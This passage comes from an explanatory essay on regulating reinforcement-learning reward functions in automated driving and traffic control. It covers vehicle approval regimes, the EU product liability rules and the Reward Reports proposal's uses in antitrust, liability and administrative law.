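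A reward function could support such an argument. If a company claims that its car puts avoiding collisions ahead of saving time, the break-even crash rate is direct evidence for or against that claim. The company could instead rely on crash statistics and simulation results without mentioning the reward. Those results may be adequate for collisions, but they won't reveal much about the side street where cars wait longer or the lane that carries fewer cars, since neither is a safety failure.

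The main legal regimes differ in how much they require before a car reaches the road.

- UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. The manufacturer has to explain the system's design and safety concept to an approval authority, which also audits how the company manages safety.
- Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a criminal offence.
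- In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. Since 2021 the federal regulator has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.
- California adds a permit system, in which its Department of Motor Vehicles approves the areas and conditions in which a company's driverless cars may operate.

An official could use either the British offence or the UN audit to uncover a reward function if they thought to ask for it, but none of the four regimes is designed around that request.

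The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers claims made after somebody has suffered harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. In deciding whether a product was defective, judges must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.

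These rules give a manufacturer a reason to keep good design records, since it may need them to defend itself. They offer less protection to people with small or scattered losses. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so someone who spends an extra ten minutes a day at a red light has no claim under it.

### Antitrust, liability and administrative law

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues propose using Reward Reports in three branches of American law. In antitrust, they are concerned about a company whose fleet grows large enough to set the terms on which everyone else uses the road. American courts often judge a restriction on competition by the rule of reason, under which they ask whether its benefits justify its effects. If the company had recorded the alternative designs it considered, an authority could ask why it chose the one that shut others out.

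They also suggest treating a dominant fleet as a common carrier, a business such as a railway that has to serve everybody on fair terms. A third party might then set or oversee the fleet's performance targets. Another option is a public interface through which regulators could check that the cars' sensors don't ignore particular road users.

Under liability law, a designer is negligent only if the harm was foreseeable and preventable, and a company can plausibly argue that it didn't foresee what a learned policy would do. The white paper describes Reward Reports as "design receipts" that would weaken this defence. Suppose a fleet learns to manipulate the signals in a residential area. If the designers never recorded the behaviour, they may be at fault. If they recorded it and the city approved the fleet anyway, the city shares the fault. If the fleet's managers hid the report, the blame shifts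 to them.

If writing down a risk makes it foreseeable, a company's lawyers can conclude that the safest report is a vague one. Strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm whether or not it was careless, removes much of the incentive to be vague, because a vague report no longer protects the company. The EU's presumption against companies that refuse to disclose evidence has a similar effect. The proposal would probably work better under rules like these than under negligence alone.

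Administrative law, which governs what public agencies do, becomes relevant when an agency hands part of its job to a vendor. The white paper describes a hypothetical private system that recommends which businesses to close during an epidemic, where the officials don't understand the technical choices and the vendor doesn't understand the public-health judgements. A Reward Report would record who decided what. The white paper also discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz to hold some AI systems to the constitutional limits that bind the government. A court would ask whether the vendor performs a traditional state function, whether the state compelled or strongly encouraged the vendor's actions, and whether the vendor and the state are closely entwined.

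A company that ran a city's traffic lights might then have to answer freedom of information requests about how it weighs pedestrians against cars. In the longer run, Gilbert and colleagues want public authorities to certify reinforcement learning systems for particular uses, and want their designers to have a standing like that of civil engineers.

### Secrecy, foresight and enforcement

A regulator can review a reward function in confidence. Companies will have some grounds for objecting that it is a trade secret, since good weights can take years to tune, but that is an argument only against publishing it. Under the AI Act, companies keep their documentation available to authorities and have no general duty to publish it. A company could also publish figures derived from the reward, such as the break-even crash rate, without revealing the formula. If it discloses nothing, outsiders have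 to document the reward themselves, as Hugging Face points out, and the MuZero report shows how little they can find out.

Another objection is that nobody can foresee what a learning system will do once people start reacting to it. Gilbert and colleagues agree that setting out every possible specification in advance is unrealistic, so they propose to keep revising the report. In their traffic example, the section on affected groups warns that the system might treat heavy vehicles badly. But they show only version 0.6, written after the diesel problem came to light, so a reader can't tell whether anybody foresaw the problem. To judge foresight, a regulator would need every earlier version, with dates.

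The more worrying possibility is that companies will fill in the forms and nobody will read them. New York's hiring audits are a discouraging precedent. Documentation for AI models is also hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about how to use a model, and proposes a common core of 20 to 30 fields. That would make omissions easier to spot, but somebody would still have to check the contents of those fields.

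The traffic example shows why a useful reviewer would need time to recalculate, the right to ask questions and the power to delay a launch until they are answered. The paper gives the length of a training run as one hour, in steps of 0.2 seconds, "giving 1800 steps". An hour contains 18,000 such steps. If the real number was 1,800, each run lasted six minutes, which leaves much less time for a queue to build up. One passage also places the waves at an exit, while a caption attributes them to cars entering the freeway. Such errors do no harm in an invented report, but this paper had five authors and was published with them uncorrected.

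Even a perfect review would leave some disagreements unresolved. Diesel drivers want to use the exit, residents want the lorries off their streets, and other motorists want to keep moving. Recording these interests doesn't determine who should give way, but it makes it harder for an engineer to settle the matter by choosing a reward weight that no one else sees. In the example, the agencies refer the dispute to a taskforce, which has two regular meetings, or about twelve weeks, to recommend a change. Until then, the system stays as it is and the lorries keep using the side streets.
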